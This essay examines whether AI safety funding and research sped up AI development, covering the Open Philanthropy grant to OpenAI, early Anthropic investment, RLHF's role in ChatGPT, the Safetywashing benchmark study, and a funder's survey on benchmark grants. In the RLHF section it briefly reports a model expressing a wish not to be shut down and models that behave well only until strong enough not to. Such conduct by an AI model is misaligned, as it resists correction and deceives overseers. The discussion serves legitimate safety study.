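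The result depends just as much on what "5% more focused" means. If OpenAI devoted a tenth of its effort to alignment, the phrase could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or only to 10.5%, and neither commenter said which he meant. The second rise is a tenth as large. If it brought a tenth of the benefit, less than two days of acceleration would be enough to cancel that benefit.

The last three rows of the table differ mainly in the share of the speed-up attributed to the grant. If the grant's benefits came through the same people as the speed-up, this share changes the size of its net effect but not whether that effect was good or bad. Suppose the grant accounted for 1% of the safety-motivated staff at OpenAI. It would then be responsible for 1% of the acceleration they caused and 1% of the good they did. Raising the share to 10% would make both effects ten times larger, and the grant would still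 be net positive only if those staff, taken together, did more good than harm.

Karnofsky could use his board seat to influence OpenAI even if the grant brought in no engineers. A defender can therefore accept that the staff did more harm than good and still support the grant, provided that the seat was valuable enough and the grant drew few people in. This defence depends heavily on what Karnofsky did on the board, so the confidentiality around his time there is a serious obstacle to judging the grant.

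A commenter in the thread concluded that the grant had paid off, because OpenAI had just announced that it would devote 20% of its computing power to alignment. Will Aldred pointed out that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, spread over four years, while the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the amount would grow about 311-fold in four years, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would equal only about 0.06% of the 2027 amount. Karnofsky had also left the board well over a year before OpenAI made the promise, so crediting it to the grant requires assuming that his influence lasted.

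Karnofsky agreed on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that acceleration is bad, all else being equal. But he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, since he thought it cared more about the risks of AI than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

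His overall verdict on the grant is unclear. In the published transcript he says he doesn't look back on it "as one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones", which contradicts itself. He probably meant that he does regard it as one of the better ones, because he next says "but" and mentions other work that failed.

### The first money for Anthropic

Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He defended it in an online exchange with a critic who thought he and Moskovitz should have helped prevent another AI company from getting started.

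Tallinn mainly argued that his money was replaceable. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, he wrote, and if he had declined, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the beginning, perhaps at a better valuation for the founders. If that is true, his investment caused little or no acceleration. It still did some good, because he gives his profits to safety work and an ordinary investor would have kept them. He added that he can give more when his wealth grows, and that his giving is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when shares in AI companies tend to do well.

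This argument is better than the usual claim that somebody else would have done it anyway, which discounts a project's benefits along with its harms. The harm here comes from Anthropic having money, which other investors could have supplied, while the benefit depends on what a particular shareholder does with the profits.

But Tallinn agreed that investing signals approval. He said this had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it at the time with two prominent critics of AI development. Another potential investor had declined to invest for that reason. Tallinn thought it plausible, though unclear, that being able to point to "aligned" investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. It was not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined, but he acknowledged that the difference might still emerge.

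When the critic asked whether the safety work he had paid for made up for the extra competition, Tallinn answered that "sign uncertainty sucks" and that this uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms comes up repeatedly in the funding rounds of his Survival and Flourishing Fund. In venture capital, he said, he could hardly recall anyone worrying that a start-up might be net-negative. Investors who assume that new companies are good for the world have little reason to make an exception for AI, and those who worry find it harder to raise money. This supports his prediction that others would have invested, but it also means that their willingness to invest is no evidence that Anthropic was good for the world.

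### Whether others would have supplied the same things

A donor who backs an AI company can give it money, an endorsement and, indirectly, recruits. The company could get some of these elsewhere much more easily than others.

There is a good case that Anthropic could have raised the money without its early investors. The critic eventually agreed that venture capitalists were interested enough by 2021 for the company to have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. Anthropic's next funding round is weaker evidence than it looks, because by far the largest investment, $500 million, came from FTX, the company of Sam Bankman-Fried, who also had close links to effective altruism. Tallinn also thought that the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. Venture capital might therefore have produced a more commercial Anthropic, which could have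 moved faster and taken less care. If so, the early investors made Anthropic less commercial, even though it would have existed without them.

The 2017 grant to OpenAI is a harder case. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that Musk was OpenAI's main funder and gave it $38 million over its first years. The $30 million grant was therefore a substantial addition. The commenter on the funder's side saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round sooner and created its for-profit company earlier, or its first backers would have given more, since they had promised up to $1 billion. He even hoped that the grant had slowed things down.

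A sceptic in that discussion compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. The grant pays for thirty draws. If OpenAI could already afford 100, its chance of at least one success rises from

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% to 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%.

If it could already afford 300, the chance rises only from about 95% to 96%. The commenter on the funder's side rejected the analogy. The commenter had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, and had seen investors pay for a good story and modest milestones, and so argued that OpenAI would not have needed a dramatic success to raise another $30 million. The dispute is therefore largely about how much money OpenAI could have raised elsewhere before it had much to show.

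The replaceability argument doesn't apply to endorsement, because a venture capitalist can't tell worried researchers that the field's leading safety funder trusts a company. Open Philanthropy could, and its write-up listed legitimacy among the expected benefits of working with a laboratory. It remains uncertain how many people the endorsement influenced and what they would have done otherwise. The critic of the Anthropic investment added that investors find it socially harder to speak against a company they have backed. He suggested that investors publish their concerns before investing, so that engineers considering a job would know what to watch for.

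Estimating a recruit's effect requires asking whom the company would have hired instead and what the recruit would have done otherwise. If the substitute were equally good, the recruit would add nothing to the company's speed, though the field might still lose a safety researcher. The company would gain more from an exceptional recruit than their job title suggests. Amodei and Christiano, the two people named in Open Philanthropy's write-up of the grant, already worked at OpenAI when the grant was made. The grant therefore can't have brought them in, although it may have given them a reason to stay.

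The argument is thus strongest for money and weakest for endorsement. This is a problem for defenders of both deals, whose best evidence that the harm was small is about money. Open Philanthropy said that money was not the main point of its grant, and Tallinn's own doubts were about approval and recruitment.

### The argument inside Anthropic

Anthropic now uses a version of the same argument for itself. In 2022 Dario and Daniela Amodei said that the company needed models close to the state of the art to study their dangers, but that it should not race ahead or stir up excitement about giant models. In February 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over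 its competitors. Its stated reason was that a company that holds back alone lets less responsible ones get ahead.

If rivals would immediately fill the gap, a company that pauses loses influence without slowing AI development. But every leading company can say this about the others, and if they all act on it, they create the race that each cites as its reason not to pause. One critic called the argument an excuse for a choice that nobody had forced on Anthropic. Whether he is right depends on how much a pause by one leading company would slow the others, and none has yet paused long enough to find out.

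Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that a competitive company can work out cheap ways to reduce risk that others then copy. It can also gain staff and customers by being responsible, which pushes rivals to do the same, and it can publish what it learns about its own models. All of this depends on the company staying near the front. Karnofsky said he had been unsure a few years earlier whether a company could compete while putting safety first. He thought Anthropic was managing it, but that this might not last.

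In the same interview, he was less enthusiastic than before about unusual governance structures, which can fail in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash. Looking back about five years, to roughly the end of his time on OpenAI's board, he said that for many of the things people in AI safety were excited about, it is still unclear whether they helped or harmed.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. The other two also require its rivals to act. The replaceability argument, that competitors would take the place of a company that slowed down, is no reason to refuse them, because the competitors would be slowing down too. The critic of the early investments had proposed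 something similar on a smaller scale, that safety donors jointly refuse to fund new AI companies. That proposal was weaker because venture capitalists would not have joined.

### Donations from Anthropic's staff

One very visible benefit of Anthropic's success is the money its co-founders and staff could give away. The co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Staff have been able to sell shares through a $6 billion offer to buy them, and expect a stock market listing to let them sell more. Someone who owned 1% of the company at the February valuation and gave away 80% of it would donate about $3 billion, more than seven times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety grants in 2025.

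By Tallinn's own argument, the first investors deserve no credit for most of these donations. If venture capital would have funded Anthropic anyway, its founders and staff would still have become rich, and they would presumably have been as generous. Only the donations that early investors make from their own profits are additional. To credit the investors with the staff's donations as well, a defender would have to say that Anthropic needed the early money, and would then have to accept that the investors share responsibility for any acceleration.

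The donations also give their recipients a stake in whether funding Anthropic is judged a mistake. A critic argued in 2026 that organisations that test AI models or propose rules for AI companies may come to depend on people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares. Donors would not have to threaten anyone. If they simply prefer work that is compatible with Anthropic's success, groups that want the company to slow down or stop will receive less money, and in time fewer people will argue that funding it was a mistake.

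The critic acknowledged that Anthropic's staff hold varied opinions, that some object to its policies, and that some may fund its opponents. Governments and foundations with no ties to the industry are also spending more on AI safety, which could weaken the effect. The critic did not know what conflict-of-interest rules organisations such as Coefficient Giving have.

Karnofsky's wife is Anthropic's president, and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours put the family's stake at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky said in the interview that he has never cared much about money, but that he did not expect people to believe this and that they should examine his arguments with his incentives in mind. This advice is reasonable but hard to follow when the facts that would settle the argument, such as what he achieved on OpenAI's board, are confidential.

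The critic made predictions that others could check within five years. If the worry is justified, money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety non-profits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI development should grow more slowly than the rest. If most of the money comes from outside the industry and the field's findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic, the worry was wrong. The critic called these rough hypotheses and had no current figures as a baseline. The first prediction, if it came true, would show only that the field depends on Anthropic's money. The second would be hard to interpret, since groups can also grow slowly because their work is poor, and many of the people best placed to judge that work would also be receiving money from Anthropic shares.

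## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Safety researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. RLHF began as research on making AI do what people want, so it is a better case than the OpenAI grant for testing whether safety research can speed up AI development as a side effect.

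### How the method works

A language model is first trained to predict the next words of a text. It may then contain a lot of information and still be a poor assistant. For example, it may answer a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers' first step in fixing this is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them.

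RLHF adds comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. This is easier than writing an ideal answer, and far easier than writing a formula for what makes an answer good. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that fits the choices people made. The usual formula is

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

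If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time, and with a 2-point lead, 88% of the time.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so the model can be trained on far more requests than people could judge. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates and people would dislike.

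### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers when it made its grant to OpenAI, led much of this work. Christiano (2023) explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he took it up because he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so. He wanted to work on remedies, such as using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought that even training on expensive human judgments was impractical.

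In the best-known demonstration from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, though nobody had written down what counts as a good backflip. Christiano had considered using simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

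Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018 to apply the method to language models, and the team finished its first project the next year. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind. The team refined the method until it seemed ready for production use, and some members began putting it into OpenAI's products. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

In early 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a set of models trained this way. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For a safety researcher, this was evidence that the method made models do what users asked. But a blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities, on the grounds that a model roughly a hundred times smaller performed equally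 well. That overstates the result, since people can prefer a small model's answers even if it contains less knowledge. Still, the post shows how quickly an outsider recognized the method's commercial value.

ChatGPT appeared that November. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, according to a Reuters report that a commenter quotes under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Critics argue that RLHF turned language models into products companies could sell, and that ChatGPT's success then drew in money and pushed Google and Microsoft into a race. Helen Toner describes the same harm in her account of rivals skipping safety procedures after the release.

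### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He defends the early work on RLHF, arguing that researchers needed a basic solution before they could make much progress on harder problems. Warnings that the method would fail on some future system would have convinced few people if nobody had implemented it. Working systems also let researchers check their predictions about failure, and more ambitious schemes use many of the same parts. He does not claim that all RLHF research is good, and he rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is the same as progress on alignment.

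In the comments, he wrote that the argument against this benefit he found most compelling was that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to give interesting results on fairly small models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

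In response to the charge that RLHF accelerated AI progress, he first argued that it mattered little to companies' profits at the time. Imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and developers had other rough fixes for obvious faults. He expected the method to become more valuable, but the more valuable it became, the more certain it was that someone would have developed it anyway. He also expected safety research generally to account for little of the progress in capabilities, because few people do it and they are not trying to advance capabilities.

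He also doubts that keeping AI useless is a sensible way to delay it. He compares this to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public turns against them. If models remain clumsy, people underestimate them and spend less until they find out what the models can do, and then spending rises abruptly. He would rather that the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because the cheaper runs would leave more room for a sudden jump. He also expects most useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so time lost early on matters less. He thinks these effects cancel most of what the field would gain by avoiding RLHF.

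If this argument is right, it excuses not only RLHF but most early acceleration, including acceleration by people with no interest in safety. Christiano also assumes that companies would rush to catch up once they noticed what their models could do. One commenter replied that it would be better if everybody then decided not to rush. Christiano's assumption seems more realistic, but he doesn't estimate how much of the lost time would be regained.

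Another complaint is that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad but leaves harmful behavior that looks fine. Christiano answers that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that developers who wanted to hide a fault would have found another way. He also thinks RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading the people who supervise it.

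Some critics think RLHF is less safe than training a model only to imitate people. Christiano thinks this is probably false for equally useful models, but he is unsure and would like to see experiments. One commenter worried that RLHF gives models a stronger tendency to pursue goals, and pointed to work by Anthropic in which a model trained this way expressed a wish not to be shut down. Another replied that, in the same work, large models without RLHF behaved in much the same way.

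The objection Christiano takes most seriously is that training on human evaluations can't lead to safe AI at all. If that were true, most of the benefits he claims would not be real, and he grants that this would be a powerful argument against the work. He doesn't believe it, but two people who disagree about this objection could agree on how much RLHF sped up AI and still disagree about whether it was net-negative.

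In a footnote he added later, he guessed "wildly" at his own contribution. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not in the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent then and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Both estimates cover his early work on training language models as well as RLHF.

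### How much ChatGPT owed to the method

The main critic in the comments, evidently the Oliver whom Christiano mentions in the footnote, thought the harm was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited RLHF with most of its success. He argued that GPT-3 had been available for a year and a half (actually nearly two and a half) without anyone turning it into a comparable product. He added that Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, was the only other capabilities-focused company to have built its own RLHF system. DeepMind had in fact announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Irving was one of its authors, so Sparrow is weak evidence that companies would have built such systems without OpenAI's safety researchers.

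Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off for other reasons. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the public, made it easy to use, and released it when few people realised how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought people would eventually have discovered what the models could do, probably when GPT-4 came out. He said it was reasonable to think OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT was destructive, but not to assume that all of the resulting investment would not otherwise have happened.

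They then tried to quantify it. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought about half of that might vary from year to year, and about half of the variation might depend on products such as ChatGPT. That came to $50 billion to $125 billion for all such products, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that. Christiano had not realised that the critic was defining investment so broadly. The $10 billion no longer seemed unreasonable to him as an increase of 2% to 5% in the total.

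The remaining disagreement about how much ChatGPT sped up AI was smaller than the tone of the exchange suggests. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building general AI and saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race. After seeing ChatGPT's user numbers, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

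These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF also depends on its share of ChatGPT's effect. The critic put that share at half or more, so his original estimate implies at least four to eight weeks for RLHF. Christiano gave no share, but if it were a tenth, his estimate for RLHF would be 0.7 to 2.8 days. The critic's lowest figure would then be ten times Christiano's highest, and much of that gap comes from the difference in assumed shares.

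Two models that OpenAI had released offer some evidence about the share: text-davinci-002, trained by supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano reported that head-to-head comparisons showed a real but modest improvement. One user who worked with these models most days noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and a much less clear one after that. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and noticed at once that ChatGPT was better.

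The comparison is limited evidence about the value of human feedback. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 partly on answers that human reviewers rated highly, so the earlier model had already learned from human feedback. OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models. A modest difference between them suggests that the reinforcement learning step added little, but it doesn't show how well OpenAI would have done without the human ratings, which also came out of its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

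A second piece of evidence came in February 2023, when Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine and it became hostile to some users. Nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it, but the critic relied on an outside researcher's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and he concluded that the next best method produced a product no company could sell. Someone replied that poor training was to blame, because the Bing chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Another commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. This would explain why ordinary test scores hardly moved while the commercial value rose a lot.

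The critic cared less about the lost weeks than about the number of companies in the race. He expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the existing laboratories and thought their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. Another commenter thought it could make regulation easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals and a wave of startling products might make the public want regulation. Christiano thought that alerting the world to AI a week sooner might even be good. Better figures on investment would not settle whether the overall effect was good or bad, a problem known as sign uncertainty.

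Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work had made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm if they would not have. Christiano rejected both claims. He said that most scientific work matters because it makes something happen sooner or in a different way, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the good ones. He is right that work can have an effect even if others would eventually have done it. But an earlier start for RLHF also brought forward its commercial uses, and because the follow-up research did not work well on the models of the time, the head start may have been worth little to safety.

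The same commenter compared some of the research Christiano recommends, which deliberately creates small examples of dangerous behaviour, to experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Christiano thought most of this research carried little risk, because a weak AI that outwits a weak supervisor threatens nobody. But he accepted that researchers tend to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because the people least worried about risky work are the ones who choose it. He therefore thought outside oversight was reasonable. Applicants likewise tend to underestimate the dangers of their projects when a funder asks about them.

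### Spillover and direct work

In 2023 a potential donor told the Long-Term Future Fund that they would have given it $300,000 to $400,000 that day, but worried that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. One of the fund's managers gave a narrower defence than Christiano's, agreeing that safety-minded people had advanced capabilities but saying that the overwhelming majority of advances came from people who were trying to make them. GPT-3, for example, was not a by-product of alignment research. The only exception the manager could think of was a few people who had started applied work on RLHF. The manager wrote that those who made language models commercially viable in this way "did not do a good thing", but was unsure exactly what had happened and how much the safety field had contributed.

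Another manager of the fund was gloomier about the field's overall record but gave a similar account of the source of the damage. This manager attributed most of the harm to people who were worried about AI and then founded companies or introduced founders to investors. Among technical safety projects, RLHF was probably the strongest candidate for having done harm.

The first manager also guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that only touches on it. Suppose that one AI researcher in fifty works on safety and that each advances capabilities a tenth as much as a colleague who is trying to. Safety research then supplies about

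(1 × 0.1) / (49 + 1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.2%

of all progress in capabilities. Over fifteen years that comes to about eleven days for the entire field. The one in fifty is invented, but the result would still be small if it were one in twenty.

This is reassuring about the average safety project, but a funder has to judge particular ones. If most of the spillover comes from one or two methods that companies adopt, such as RLHF, then the projects that developed those methods do far more harm than the average, and nearly all others do less.

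The managers' distinction also depends on what counts as aiming at capabilities. The RLHF work moved from a safety team to a product team at the same company, with some of the same people. Anyone who counts the later stage as direct work on capabilities can say that safety research has almost never caused serious spillover, but mainly because of how they defined capabilities work. The first manager avoided this by calling applied RLHF an exception. Neither manager listed advances that others could check, so the claim rests on the judgment of two well-placed people.

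If it is right, funders should worry less about published safety methods and more about companies and careers. Christiano expressed a similar view in the comments. He said the main argument that he had done harm was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all, and that RLHF mattered less.

### Testing safety benchmarks for hidden capabilities

A funder would prefer a measurement to these guesses. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) offer one for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. They test whether a model's score on a safety benchmark reflects anything beyond its general ability. If it doesn't, a company can raise the score by training a larger model, then present this general improvement as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. They think grant applications are one source of it, because researchers seeking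 money from a safety funder have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work.

The test has three steps. The first is to collect the scores of a few dozen language models on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. The second is to combine these into one capabilities score per model, using the weighted mix of tests that varied most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 models trained as chatbots. The third is to rank the models by capabilities and by each safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

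| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
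| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure capabilities. They also found that arguments about what a benchmark ought to measure were a poor guide to the results. They recommend that new safety benchmarks be published with their correlation with capabilities.

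Their clearest example concerns calibration, which means being as confident as one's accuracy justifies. One common measure, the Brier score, penalises errors in a model's stated probabilities, and a lower score is better. Take a model that is right 95% of the time and always says it is 95% sure, and another that is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. On yes-or-no questions their scores are

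0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24,

so the more accurate model looks about five times better on a quality in which the two are equal. Across the chatbots, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. A different measure, which looks only at the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%. A researcher can therefore sometimes remove the capabilities from a safety measure by choosing a better formula.

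The 40% cutoff is imprecise. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0% to 69%, and the uncertainty is even larger because many of the models are closely related. The test can distinguish ETHICS from jailbreaks, but it can't reliably distinguish Discrim-Eval, at 33.2%, from a benchmark at 45.8%. The figures are for models available by mid-2024, and Ren and colleagues say that developers should repeat the test as training methods change. They left out several areas, including research on what happens inside models, because those had no well-established benchmarks.

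A high correlation suggests that a safety property will improve as models improve, so work on it may be unnecessary. The property can still be important, and someone may need the improvement before the next generation of models arrives. A test that gave random scores would have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't by itself make a benchmark good.

For a funder worried about acceleration, the main difficulty is that the test measures whether more capable models get better safety scores, while spillover happens when safety work makes AI more capable or easier to sell. In the case of RLHF, InstructGPT won on human preference, which Ren and colleagues found to rise with capabilities, so their test would have given a funder some warning. Yet the small InstructGPT model beat one more than a hundred times its size, so greater scale can't explain its win. A funder might reasonably have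 taken this as a real gain in safety at a given level of capabilities, but according to the critics, the same gain made chatbots worth selling.

A direct test would be to train one copy of a language model with RLHF and another with the best alternative, put both behind the same interface, and see which one people used and paid for. OpenAI could have done this in 2022, but it would have learned only how much RLHF added to its own product. It would still have had to guess how soon a rival would have developed the same thing.

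## A funder's survey on whether its benchmark grants would do harm

When Open Philanthropy explained its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it did not mention that the grant might speed up AI development. Six years later, Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior grantmakers, planned a programme to measure what AI systems could do in the real world. She told 47 experienced people in AI safety by email that she expected the programme to shorten the time until superhuman AI arrived. She thought it would still do more good than harm, and she asked whether they agreed.

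### What the programme paid for

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the results to the model. In 2023 most benchmarks tested only whether a model could answer self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy thought these tests could not show whether agents would soon outperform people in most professions or barely affect those professions. It also thought that good decisions about safety rules depended on the answer.

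In November 2023, Open Philanthropy announced two funding calls in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023). One was for benchmarks of AI agents doing work with real consequences, and the other was for other evidence of AI's impact, such as randomised trials of whether AI tools make workers more productive, polls on how people use them, and expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy expected to make benchmark grants of $300,000 to $3 million, and it closed the benchmark call in July 2024 after funding $25 million.

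Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would make a sceptic take mass automation or catastrophe more seriously, and a low score would reassure someone who expected them soon. It therefore looked for tasks from real professions, with the hardest tasks taking a human expert several hours. It also wanted scores that would rise gradually as agents improved.

Cotra saw two ways the benchmarks could speed up AI development. Good results might show companies a commercial use and attract investment, and researchers might use the tests to learn which changes to a model's design or training worked. A benchmark also gives developers a score to compete over, and its tasks can become training material. For example, if a program can check whether a model has fixed a bug, a developer can let the model try thousands of bugs and reward the fixes that work. Whoever builds a benchmark also needs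 a competent agent to try it on. The funder excluded proposals whose main aim was a better agent, but accepted that some grantees would improve agents along the way.

The slides for a webinar about the calls, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, mention keeping some benchmarks private as one remedy. Developers would find it harder to train on the tasks, but sceptics would also find it harder to inspect them, and a major aim was to persuade sceptics.

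### The unilateralist's curse

Cotra ran the survey mainly to guard against the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when several people could each start a project that affects everybody, and one willing person is enough. Suppose that a project is harmful, that ten funders could pay for it, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them funds it is

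1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The project can go ahead even if none of the ten funders is careless or selfish. Only one of them has to overrate it enough to fund it, and this becomes more likely as the number of funders grows.

In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model each person's estimate as the project's true value plus a random error. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person wrongly approves about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. Their suggested remedies include sharing information, requiring a more favourable estimate before acting (to allow for the chance of being the most optimistic person in the group), and voting. In the ten-funder example, a majority would approve the harmful project only if six or more funders made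 the same mistake, which has about a 0.015% chance of happening.

A survey is an easier alternative to a vote. If most informed people think a project is harmful, the funder is probably too optimistic about it and can stop. Requiring everyone's consent would block too many good projects. If 30 advisers each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, at least one would object 96% of the time. Cotra therefore wanted to know whether a majority would stop the programme.

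The 0.015% figure holds only if funders make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same misleading argument, they will be wrong together, and the chance of a bad decision stays at 10% however they vote. The 65% figure is for ten funders, but few organisations in AI safety could have spent $25 million on benchmarks, and with three funders the chance falls to 27%. The usual example therefore probably overstates the threat that the curse posed to Cotra's programme and understates the threat from shared assumptions.

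Not everyone accepts that people should conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many historical advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, but reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up that concession. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects every kind of agent. These objections are stronger against obeying a majority than against asking for its opinion.

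Most of the people Cotra wrote to could not have paid for the programme themselves, and Bostrom and colleagues discuss whether such people should have a say. If only those able to act can vote, the vote leaves out anyone who thought the idea was bad and so never acquired the means to carry it out, which biases the result towards going ahead. There is also a moral case for including everyone the project would affect, which for superhuman AI would mean the whole world.

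### What the respondents answered

Thirty people replied. Eleven thought the programme was positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Support was therefore 25 out of 30. Cotra wrote that 29 of the 30 would not vote to stop it, which groups the four undecided people with the supporters. Many were also uneasy. Fourteen did not have a positive first instinct, including 11 who felt torn.

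It is hard to tell from the answers how sure people were. "Positive" meant that respondents were about as confident that the programme was good as they ever got on disputed questions of AI strategy, so someone whose confidence on such questions never rose above 55% could choose it at 55%. Cotra also defined the options by the probability that the programme was good, and didn't ask for numerical estimates of how bad the bad outcomes might be. A respondent who saw a 60% chance of a small benefit and a 40% chance of a much larger harm could have answered "lean positive", even though the harm would outweigh the benefit on average.

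She also told respondents to ignore opportunity cost, meaning what else the money and staff time could achieve. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most positive respondents, thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do. Ignoring opportunity cost mattered more as the programme grew. By one outside count, evaluations and benchmarks made up 68% of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy granted for technical safety work in 2024.

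Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four with no idea. He mainly doubted the benefits, because he saw a good chance that such tests would fail to measure the real problems and give people a false sense of security. Even if the tests worked, he knew of no workable plan for responding once they detected dangerous abilities. He preferred that people work immediately on hard limits to what AI systems can do. The lack of a plan is a serious objection to Cotra's case, because measurements reduce risk only if someone acts on them.

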